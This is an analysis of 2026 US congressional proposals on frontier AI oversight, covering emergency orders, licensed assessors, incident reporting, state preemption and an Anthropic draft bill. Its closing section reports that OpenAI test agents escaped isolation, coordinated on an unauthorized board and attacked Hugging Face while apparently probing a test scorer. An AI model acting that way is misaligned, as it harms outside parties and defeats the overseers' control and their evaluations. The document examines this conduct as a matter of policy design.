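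The bill would make licensed assessors immune from lawsuits unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense because no small firm could insure itself against liability for an epidemic. But this immunity would leave the risk of losing a license as almost the only discipline on assessors, and that depends on an under secretary willing to revoke licenses.

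The bill also depends on there being an office to carry it out. It mentions the under secretary's appointment in a definition and provides no staff, special hiring powers or general budget. Fees from large developers would cover only registration. The duty to retain an assessor would begin up to a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work, so it would never begin if nobody received a license. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the wait could reach 18 months even if the first license followed immediately.

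The weakest part of the design is that a developer must respond to the assessor's recommendations after a bad finding, but no clause requires it to carry them out. The fine of up to $1 million a day applies to a company that hides its records or files its response late, so a company that files on time and declines to change anything breaks no rule in this part of the bill. Publicity and worried investors may push the company to act, but that pressure may be weaker because the report will be redacted and the company will write the summary.

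Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. The group credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment afterward. Sponsors could reply that a general power to approve releases would bring back the delays of licensing. That is a fair objection to requiring prior approval of every model, but it does not justify letting a company ignore a fault that a licensed assessor has found.

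### The emergency order

An assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, after consulting the under secretary, could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against developers of any size. No earlier major congressional proposal clearly gave a federal official the power to stop a model that only its developer's staff could use.

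The procedure starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too close. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

- **March 11:** The developer has until this date to ask for an expedited hearing, and uses the full ten days.
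- **April 10:** The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, though the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen.
- **April 15:** The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.

A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making new findings. The developer could bring an ordinary court challenge only once the order was final, and the court would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. A company could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence, although it could raise a constitutional claim sooner.

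The deadlines could also hurt the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing ends and before the provisional order lapses, and cannot issue a new provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. In the example, if the hearing ran a week late, a dangerous model would be left running and the Secretary would have to wait for new facts. Extending the provisional order until the hearing ends would solve this.

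How often a Secretary could use the power depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines it as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of harm. A model that could help with a biological weapon therefore presents that risk today, even if no one tries to build the weapon for years. If that is enough, the Secretary could act on many unfavorable assessments, but under the ordinary meaning of "imminent" the Secretary would have to wait until an attack was close. Developers would litigate the question the first time it arose.

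Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum and about 18 percent of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

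This section would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration's actions in June showed why that might matter. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then lifted them at the end of the month, as Lau, Frame and Lennett recount. Members of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis. The FRONTIER Act would have required written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress within three days. An administration could still try to avoid these requirements by citing another ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

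### State laws and the sponsors' change of course

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption of state law between June and July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could keep laws on children's safety, consumer protection, civil rights, and their own use of AI, but could not use them to regulate how developers build and release models. But unlike the June draft's three-year freeze, this preemption had no end date.

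Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that Congress would permanently limit what states could do.

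*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would displace. The bill's text does not delay preemption. If the sponsors' reading is right, California could lose its power to demand incident reports on the day the bill became law, while Commerce would have 180 days to open its own reporting channel. Developers would not need a federal safety framework for a year. A clause keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement began would be a simple way to close the gap.

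On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline that changed the bill's approach to state law. Under "floor preemption", more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might proceed without him.

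Her outline also addressed several weaknesses in the auditor model. The government would assign evaluators to developers, so a company could no longer hire the most lenient one or replace one that was too strict. Who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. But government assignment creates an opportunity for favoritism, and developers will worry about opening their most valuable systems to a firm they did not choose. Selecting randomly among qualified evaluators would reduce the risk of favoritism, and strict security rules would help with the developers' concern.

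Corrective orders would let the government respond to a bad report without declaring an emergency. Developers would also have to report near misses, which often reveal a problem before it does serious harm. Under the July text, an agent that tried to leave its test environment but was stopped by a firewall might not count as an incident, because the developer never lost control. The outline would set up an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary, which addresses the complaint that the July bill created an official without much of an office. According to Politico, the new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

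The industry still preferred uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December 1 panel that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonized approach. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in taxes from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it shows little about the cost of a few frontier safety laws.

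Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, states would have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep their power over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety but was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His position suggests that even some opponents of preemption might accept a narrow federal ceiling if the federal rules were strong.

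Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. A state law could be stricter than the federal law in one way and weaker in another. For example, it might require reports of many more kinds of incident but give developers 15 days to report instead of three. Trahan could avoid years of lawsuits by having courts compare individual requirements instead of whole laws.

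On the same day as Trahan's outline, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of their own SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Senator Mark Warner's plan of the same name. Like the 2023 licensing framework, it was meant for Congress to turn into a bill. It had Republican support through Maloy, while Trahan's original partner had not accepted her changes. Beyer was also one of three co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties who planned to help write and advance AI bills.

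## Senate negotiations and the blocked AI Safety Board bill, 2026

While Obernolte and Trahan worked on their House bills, senators pursued two separate efforts. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced bills that would let the government examine frontier models before release. Ted Cruz blocked the second of these on the Senate floor in September. Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar also negotiated privately over a bill that might have let the government block a release, but they appear never to have published a text.

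### Warner's first bill

Warner was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). His July package included the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), which would have required government testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have had to register these models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before release, as PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A company that did not comply would have been fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The minimum fine in the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill was ten times as large, and even that was small for the largest developers.

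The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, so it could judge a model's cyber abilities well, but it would have had less to offer on biology. It would also have held copies of the weights, and its record of keeping secrets is imperfect. A group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017.

The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and sets no numerical threshold. The text released by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers a model that performs well, or "could be modified to" perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Altman and the Senate roadmap had both preferred a definition based on capabilities, and this one would catch a small but dangerous biological model. But a developer could not be sure that the law applied until it had tested the model, and almost any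 capable model can be modified to do something harmful. The bill's new AI Risk Board, based at NIST, would presumably have had to settle the doubtful cases.

In August, Warner and four other Democrats questioned how the administration was running its voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. They complained of haphazard responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and of unclear standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A voluntary system can be both too weak, because companies don't have to submit their models, and too arbitrary, because officials with no published standard can treat similar models differently.

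### What Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed

Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks looked more promising in September, and Gold reported on the 10th that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Thune said he hoped to "reintroduce" it soon (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). "Reintroduce" refers to the self-certification bill that he and Klobuchar wrote in 2023, but the terms under discussion went well beyond self-certification.

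The public knows most of those terms only from unnamed sources. Stan summarizes a September 11 Reuters report that relied on four unnamed people, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added details a few days later, again from aides and lobbyists. Such people often know what is in a draft, but they may describe it in ways that help their side.

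| Reported term | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Developers owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Two unnamed Senate aides |
| The Secretary of Commerce can ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products | An unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist |
| The government can block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company can challenge the decision in federal court | Unnamed sources |
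| States cannot enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models | An unnamed Senate aide and another unnamed lobbyist |
| Developers must work with government experts to verify and test models | Klobuchar, in a statement |
| The talks concern catastrophic risks such as biological or nuclear threats | Cruz, in a post on X |

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. If one developer's filter stops 97 percent of dangerous questions about biology and a competitor's stops 99.5 percent, the first filter lets through six times as many. The Secretary could call that unreasonable, and the developer could reply that nobody had a better filter when it built the model.

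Unlike the compute thresholds in earlier bills, a general duty can become stricter as safeguards improve, without a new act of Congress. But until officials or judges had decided some cases, companies would not know how much protection was enough, and a careful company might spend far more than a careless one. Published standards would help, and the law could treat a company that met them as having taken reasonable care unless it knew of a further danger.

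The Secretary would also need to know when to use the power to ask for proof. Government auditors who worked regularly with developers could help, and unlike the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, they would not depend on developers for business. However, they would need computing time and skilled staff, and none of the reports mentions a budget. According to Stan, the main dispute in the talks was over who should run the tests. In her public statement, Klobuchar committed to a role for government experts, so she would have found it hard to accept a bill that relied on company tests.

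Depending on the senator, the preemption of state laws was either a concession or a benefit of the deal. Its scope is hard to judge without a bill text, because "certain risks" could mean only weapons and loss of control, or much more.

### A short September

By September 11, the negotiators were already disagreeing over how far the bill should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). They also had little time, because the House planned to leave after the week of September 14 and not return until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

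Public alarm was unusually high that week. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei. Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but he wanted a "light touch" and thought that some people always emphasize the worst case. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress might need to act but stressed existing guardrails and corporate responsibility.

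Trump disagreed with all of this in several remarks on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Reuters reported his view that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, and took it to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The three negotiators were trying to settle difficult questions about courts and auditors in a bill that the president might well veto.

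Safety groups were also increasing their demands. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies in calling for binding government standards and independent audits of models before both internal use and release. The coalition also insisted that states keep the right to go further. The reported Senate terms might have met the demand for binding standards, but they contradicted the demand on state laws.

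The same day, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Kennedy, who had said in 2023 that senators were not nearly ready to write a good AI bill, now wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by its developer. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the subject, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

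Paul's example supports defining "advanced" carefully, but it is a weak argument against the switch for frontier models. A larger problem is that the developer would decide when to use the switch. In an emergency, the developer would have to shut down its own main product, possibly on uncertain evidence. The switch would also do nothing about copies of the weights that other people had downloaded.

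Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone by that day. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

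### September 29: an objection and an accord

That report appeared on the morning of September 29. Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that he wrote it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

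The bill would have created an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and given the government access to covered models 45 days before release. Developers would have had to report some incidents within 72 hours and the rest within 30 days. Warner's July bill had proposed access 21 days before release and only voluntary incident reporting, while the Romney bill of 2024 had proposed access 90 days before release.

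Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill because it needed unanimous consent. There is a respectable case for his objection. Unanimous consent would have sent a major bill to the House without a markup or a chance for senators to amend it. Only Democrats had sponsored the bill, so Republicans had not helped write it. A senator who thought 45 days too long, or the new board unnecessary, had no way to change the bill that day other than objecting.

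Such a bill would normally go through the Commerce Committee, but Cruz, its chair, had canceled the summer markup and had just said there would be no other before the congressional election. A senator who wanted a vote on frontier AI that fall had few options left. Warner surely expected an objection to his request, but it at least forced a Republican to object in public five weeks before the election. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

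Also on September 29, Trump and executives from leading AI companies signed a White House accord on what the administration had begun to call "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, as MeriTalk reported, though Trump called it "morally binding".

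Some of these commitments resemble duties in the bills before Congress, but under the accord, a company whose auditor finds something alarming can disagree, release the model and face no penalty. The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission has long acted against companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises about privacy. The commission could try the same argument here if the promise were clear and the commissioners were willing to enforce it.

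Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued that self-regulation is hard to sustain even for executives who mean what they say, because a company that slows down for safety can lose ground to one that doesn't. This is a better reason to doubt the accord than its signatories' character. MeriTalk reported his remarks in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. An accord among most of the leading American developers reduces this pressure a little, because each knows that the others have made the same promise, but some pressure remains because none can be sure that the others will keep it.

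### Hawley's plan to make companies pay

Hawley instead responded to the summer's incidents by proposing to make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm. He made the proposal in a newspaper article on September 29 and at a hearing the next day. Users who deploy an agent recklessly would also be liable. According to MeriTalk, prosecutors could also bring criminal charges against a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards.

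Nearly every frontier agent can write software that breaks into a computer, and its developer knows this. Most criminal cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were "reasonable", a term that was also undefined in the Senate talks. A jury would decide after the damage, already knowing which safeguard had failed. Congress could make this fairer by letting a company defend itself with evidence that it met published federal standards.

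Hawley said he had no idea whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his liability plan does not depend on the answer. It suits the harms he mentioned, such as an AI agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, because the victims can be identified, a court can put a price on the damage, and the developer can usually pay. Developers would also be liable for failures that no official thought to test for. The plan works much less well for an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

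He also rejected any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate, and any role for them in writing the rules. This recalls his 2023 warnings about capture. However, rivals that want to slow down together may need some legal permission, so refusing to allow any cooperation would make Schiff's problem harder to solve. It was not yet clear when Hawley would introduce the bill.

### Cantwell's framework

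On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-part outline. Under it, NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and agents that escape a test environment. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, with access to whatever they needed to assess the risks. Developers would disclose serious risks and report incidents, according to MeriTalk.

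This goes much further than the bill Cantwell wrote with Young in 2024, which left every test voluntary. The outline also covers children, workers, and decisions about credit and health care. It proposes a secure channel to China, modeled on the Cold War hotline to Moscow, for warnings about an AI failure that threatens either country. The channel could be valuable even if the two governments agreed on nothing else, because an attack by a runaway agent might look like an attack by the government of the country it came from.

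The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, found the plan unclear on a central point, whether covered models must pass an independent audit before release. Cantwell's introduction says developers should not release them until an audit confirms that they meet the safeguards, but the later section on audits does not repeat that condition. The outline also does not make clear who, if anyone, could take a model off the market. Cato fears that the result would be an "FDA for AI" and complains that the outline does not say whether federal law would replace state laws.

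A bill would have to correct both omissions. Cato liked Cantwell's reliance on NIST because the agency usually writes voluntary guidance that companies want to follow. But if a model needs an audit against NIST's standards before release, those standards are compulsory in practice. NIST would have to write them as precisely as a regulation, and companies would have good reason to dispute their wording.

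### An official, a board or a judge

Business Today describes a draft bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, that specifies in more detail who could stop a model. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

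The draft would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. If "registered" means only that evaluators have joined a list, Commerce might be unable to reject a bad one. The draft also includes safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and it would replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents.

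Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, including the numbers. The main difference is that the Secretary of Commerce could not order a suspension. The department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington for one, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The Senate negotiators were discussing letting the government block a model first, after which the company could go to court.

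Anthropic has an interest in making it hard for officials to stop its products. It also has a specific reason to fear them, because in June the administration forced it to withdraw public access to two models, then reversed the decision within weeks. A judge with life tenure has no campaign donors to please and cannot lose the job for ruling against the president. The judge would also have to give reasons, which other developers could read unless the case was secret.

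Courts can be slow, but under the ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Judges can also handle classified information, as a special court already does when it hears requests for national security surveillance. Their lack of technical expertise is a harder problem, because they may have to decide between experts who disagree under oath about whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus.

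The word "imminent" causes the same problem here as in the FRONTIER Act. A judge reading it in its ordinary sense could refuse the order because no attack is about to happen. A standard based on whether the model would substantially help someone cause such harm would fit biological weapons better.

An official can act faster and can have a staff of specialists, but can also act for bad reasons, or fail to act because the president does not want to upset a favored company. Court review deals with improper action but rarely helps with inaction, since judges seldom order an agency to use a power it has chosen not to use.

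Congress could also give the decision to a board, such as the one Warner wanted in the Commerce Department. Several members with different backgrounds are harder to pressure than one person, and some of them could be scientists. But a board takes time to meet and argue, and vacancies can leave it without enough members to vote. Its independence also depends on whether the president can dismiss its members. A board seems better suited to setting standards and judging test results than to deciding at short notice whether to stop a release.

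The choice should depend partly on which mistakes people can undo. If the government has to go to court first, the model stays available while the judge considers the case. That delay is tolerable when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the company can switch it off the day it loses, but much worse when the developer is about to publish the weights, because a government victory the following week would come too late.

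Stopping a harmless model also has a cost. A product that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so a wrongful two-week suspension would cost its maker roughly

14 × $55 million = $770 million.

This loss is not far below the $1 billion in damage at which Anthropic's draft would let a judge intervene. The loss would normally be much smaller for an unreleased model, because the company could keep selling its older ones. So an official's power to delay a release is easier to justify than the power to shut down a product that thousands of businesses already use.

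A sensible law might let an official pause a release for up to 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Another option is to follow merger law, under which companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and officials must persuade a court if they want to block it. Congress could similarly combine Warner's 45 days of access with the judge's role in Anthropic's proposal, if the law also required developers to wait. Officials would then have time to test the model and prepare a case, but could not keep it off the market indefinitely on their own.

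### The election and the next Congress

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Many Democrats had promised action on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

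That figure is weaker evidence about frontier models than it may seem, because the poll combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers, whereas no bill on frontier safety had come close to such a vote.

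The new majority will also need Republican votes. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats are four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Cruz will still be useful after he loses his position as chair. He said in November that he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Cantwell, who led the Commerce Committee until 2025, could return as its chair.

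Democrats disagreed about who should write the legislation. John Hickenlooper, who had cosponsored the Cantwell-Young bill, proposed a select committee on AI and withheld his support in the contest for Senate leader while he pressed for a plan. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, said he favored a joint committee because AI affects so many subjects.

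The incoming chairs were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont did not endorse the idea. Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense. Some incoming House chairs were also lobbying against a select panel in their chamber. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

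A select committee could bring together senators who understand the subject and reduce rivalry between committees, but it could also take a year to learn what the Commerce Committee already knows. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend. Unless the Senate gave this one the power to send bills to the floor, its proposals would still have to go through the chairs who had opposed creating it. To be useful, it would need that power, a narrow subject such as catastrophic risks, and a deadline.

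Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who had objected to Schumer's closed forums in 2023, wanted the new majority to work in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that secrecy helped to sink the earlier bills because neither the press nor the public understood them. They probably overstate its effect, since Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings on their licensing framework and got no further. But the 2026 talks are a good example of the harm secrecy does, because senators spent weeks on a duty of care and nobody outside could say what it would require.

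Schumer defeated Van Hollen on December 1. His office had promised an ambitious AI agenda for January, prepared with the incoming chairs, but he had not said whether he wanted a special committee. In the lame-duck session, Congress was paying more attention to exports of AI chips, which members of both parties hoped to restrict through the annual defense bill. Cruz had said a markup might take place after the election, but there was still no sign of one. Warner's bill will lapse on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first.

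## What each proposal would have let the government see

The table compares what officials would have received under five of the proposals and what they could have done with it. Warner's entry covers his July bill, S. 5061. His September bill, which Cruz blocked, would have given the government 45 days with a model instead of 21 and made incident reports mandatory.

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Who runs the tests | What developers hand over | Incident reports | Hardware information | Power to stop a model | Money |
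|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework (2023) | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses; no threshold | Developer | Information about models; records in an audit | Required, with no deadline | None | Implied by the license | None named |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations and accessible to US users | Developer, using the office's test | Test results; other materials on request | None | Location and owner of large data centers; checks on foreign buyers | Can prohibit release | $50 million authorized |
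| S. 2938 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Code, training data and weights on request | None | None, but officials must propose a monitoring plan | Only if the developer does not cooperate | None named |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26 operations; duties grow with revenue and spending | Developer; licensed assessor for the largest | Safety reports, audits, summaries of internal-use risk | Within 72 hours | None | Emergency order, including for internal use | Registration fees |
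| S. 5061 (2026) | Dangerous capabilities; no threshold | National Security Agency (NSA) | Weights and runtime details | Voluntary | Elsewhere in Warner's package | None; developer must wait 21 days | No sum reported |

The entries for Warner's bill draw on summaries by PolicyRisk and the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that his wider package also covers the data centers behind frontier models.

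No proposal fills every column. S. 5616 is the only one that names a sum of money and the only one that would have given officials a list of large data centers, but it does not provide for incident reports. A senator choosing among the bills would have had to decide which missing information mattered least. That depends on the case, so it helps to apply the bills to a few examples.

### A large model released to the public

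Suppose a company with $20 billion a year in revenue starts training a model on January 1, using 2 × 10^26 operations in total. Its staff begin using the model on April 1, and the company releases it on July 1. Assume Congress has passed the proposal in question and every rule is in force.

The NSA would have the weights by June 10 under S. 5061, and the government would have access to the model by May 17 under Warner's September bill. No other proposal sets a firm date before release for the government to see the model itself.

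Three weeks is enough time to attack a model with jailbreaks and see what it reveals. Measuring how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory requires a trial with volunteers, which would probably take more than three weeks and would be hard to finish even in 45 days.

Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could see far more, and earlier. Developers' duties begin with the first steps toward a training run, so the Secretary could ask for the training data at that stage. But the bill does not require developers to tell the government about themselves or their training runs. Officials would have to learn about a model from the press, unless "participating" in the program includes notifying them. A duty to give notice before training would have required developers to file one form.

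Under S. 5616, officials would know the address of the data center but not what was running in it. They would receive reports on safeguards and security at times set by regulation. They might not receive the test results until June 30, because the bill does not clearly require a developer to wait for an answer before release.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the government regular information. By the end of June, the company would normally have sent a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. By July 1, it would have to publish a report on the new model, including the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment it had made under its safety framework. It could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but the House text would require it to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. The bill would prohibit knowingly false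 statements in the report, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

So the under secretary could get the full results on the same day that customers get the model. Those results would help the under secretary decide what to examine next, but not whether the release was wise. The licensed assessor's next report might come months later.

The FRONTIER Act would let more people see the results than the other bills would. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and assessors' reports, and could sue over violations. Congress would get much less. The yearly incident report it receives, first due by January 1, 2028, would contain only anonymized totals, so members could not use it to identify a company that repeatedly lost control of its models.

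The 2023 framework gives no dates. If the license belonged to the company, as the text seems to suggest, the oversight body might receive only a register entry for this model.

Companies also keep changing models after releasing them. Suppose that in October the company publishes the weights of a model it had offered only on its own servers. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. S. 5616 does not specify when an altered model needs a new test. A developer could plausibly argue that it had already tested the model in June, although safeguards are much easier to remove once anyone can download the model.

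### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them.

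METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

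*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions the escape of two models, which is compatible with the figure of 1,200 agents. An agent is a running copy of a model with tools and a task, and a developer can run as many copies as it has chips for.

OpenAI's leading models of 2026 very likely exceeded 10^26 operations, so S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would have covered them whether or not they were on sale. Under S. 5616, a model that no outsider could use might not have counted as "accessible to users", so any duty that depended on that phrase might not have applied either. The 2023 framework used GPT-4 as its example of a covered model, so OpenAI would have needed a license.

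S. 5061 fits the episode better than the other bills in one respect, because the definition released by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models", which might describe many agents working together. The other bills use the amount of computing that went into training each model, which is the same for a thousand cooperating copies as for one.

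Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly have required a report within a fixed time. Developers would have had 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had happened. If OpenAI first reached that point on July 20, its deadline would have been July 23, ten days after the attack ended and a week after Hugging Face told the public.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, by a commentator who is not a lawyer, says the bill would require developers to report any escape from a test environment as a loss of control, even if it does no damage. That reading seems right, because the bill excludes deception that a test is designed to provoke but has no such exclusion for loss of control.

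The reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an escape, so a company that watches its agents closely has to report sooner than one that reads none of its agents' messages and can wait until the victim complains. Congress could instead start the deadline when a developer using reasonable care would have known of the escape. The 2023 Thune-Klobuchar bill used a similar standard for false certificates.

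The report could contain little detail. The bill requires it to give the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the under secretary demands by regulation. The three items the bill names would not explain how isolated agents came to share a message board.

S. 2938 would not have required a report, but once the attack was public, the Secretary of Energy could have investigated more deeply by demanding the messages, the code and the weights. Officials might never have learned of the attack if the agents had targeted a company that chose not to disclose it.

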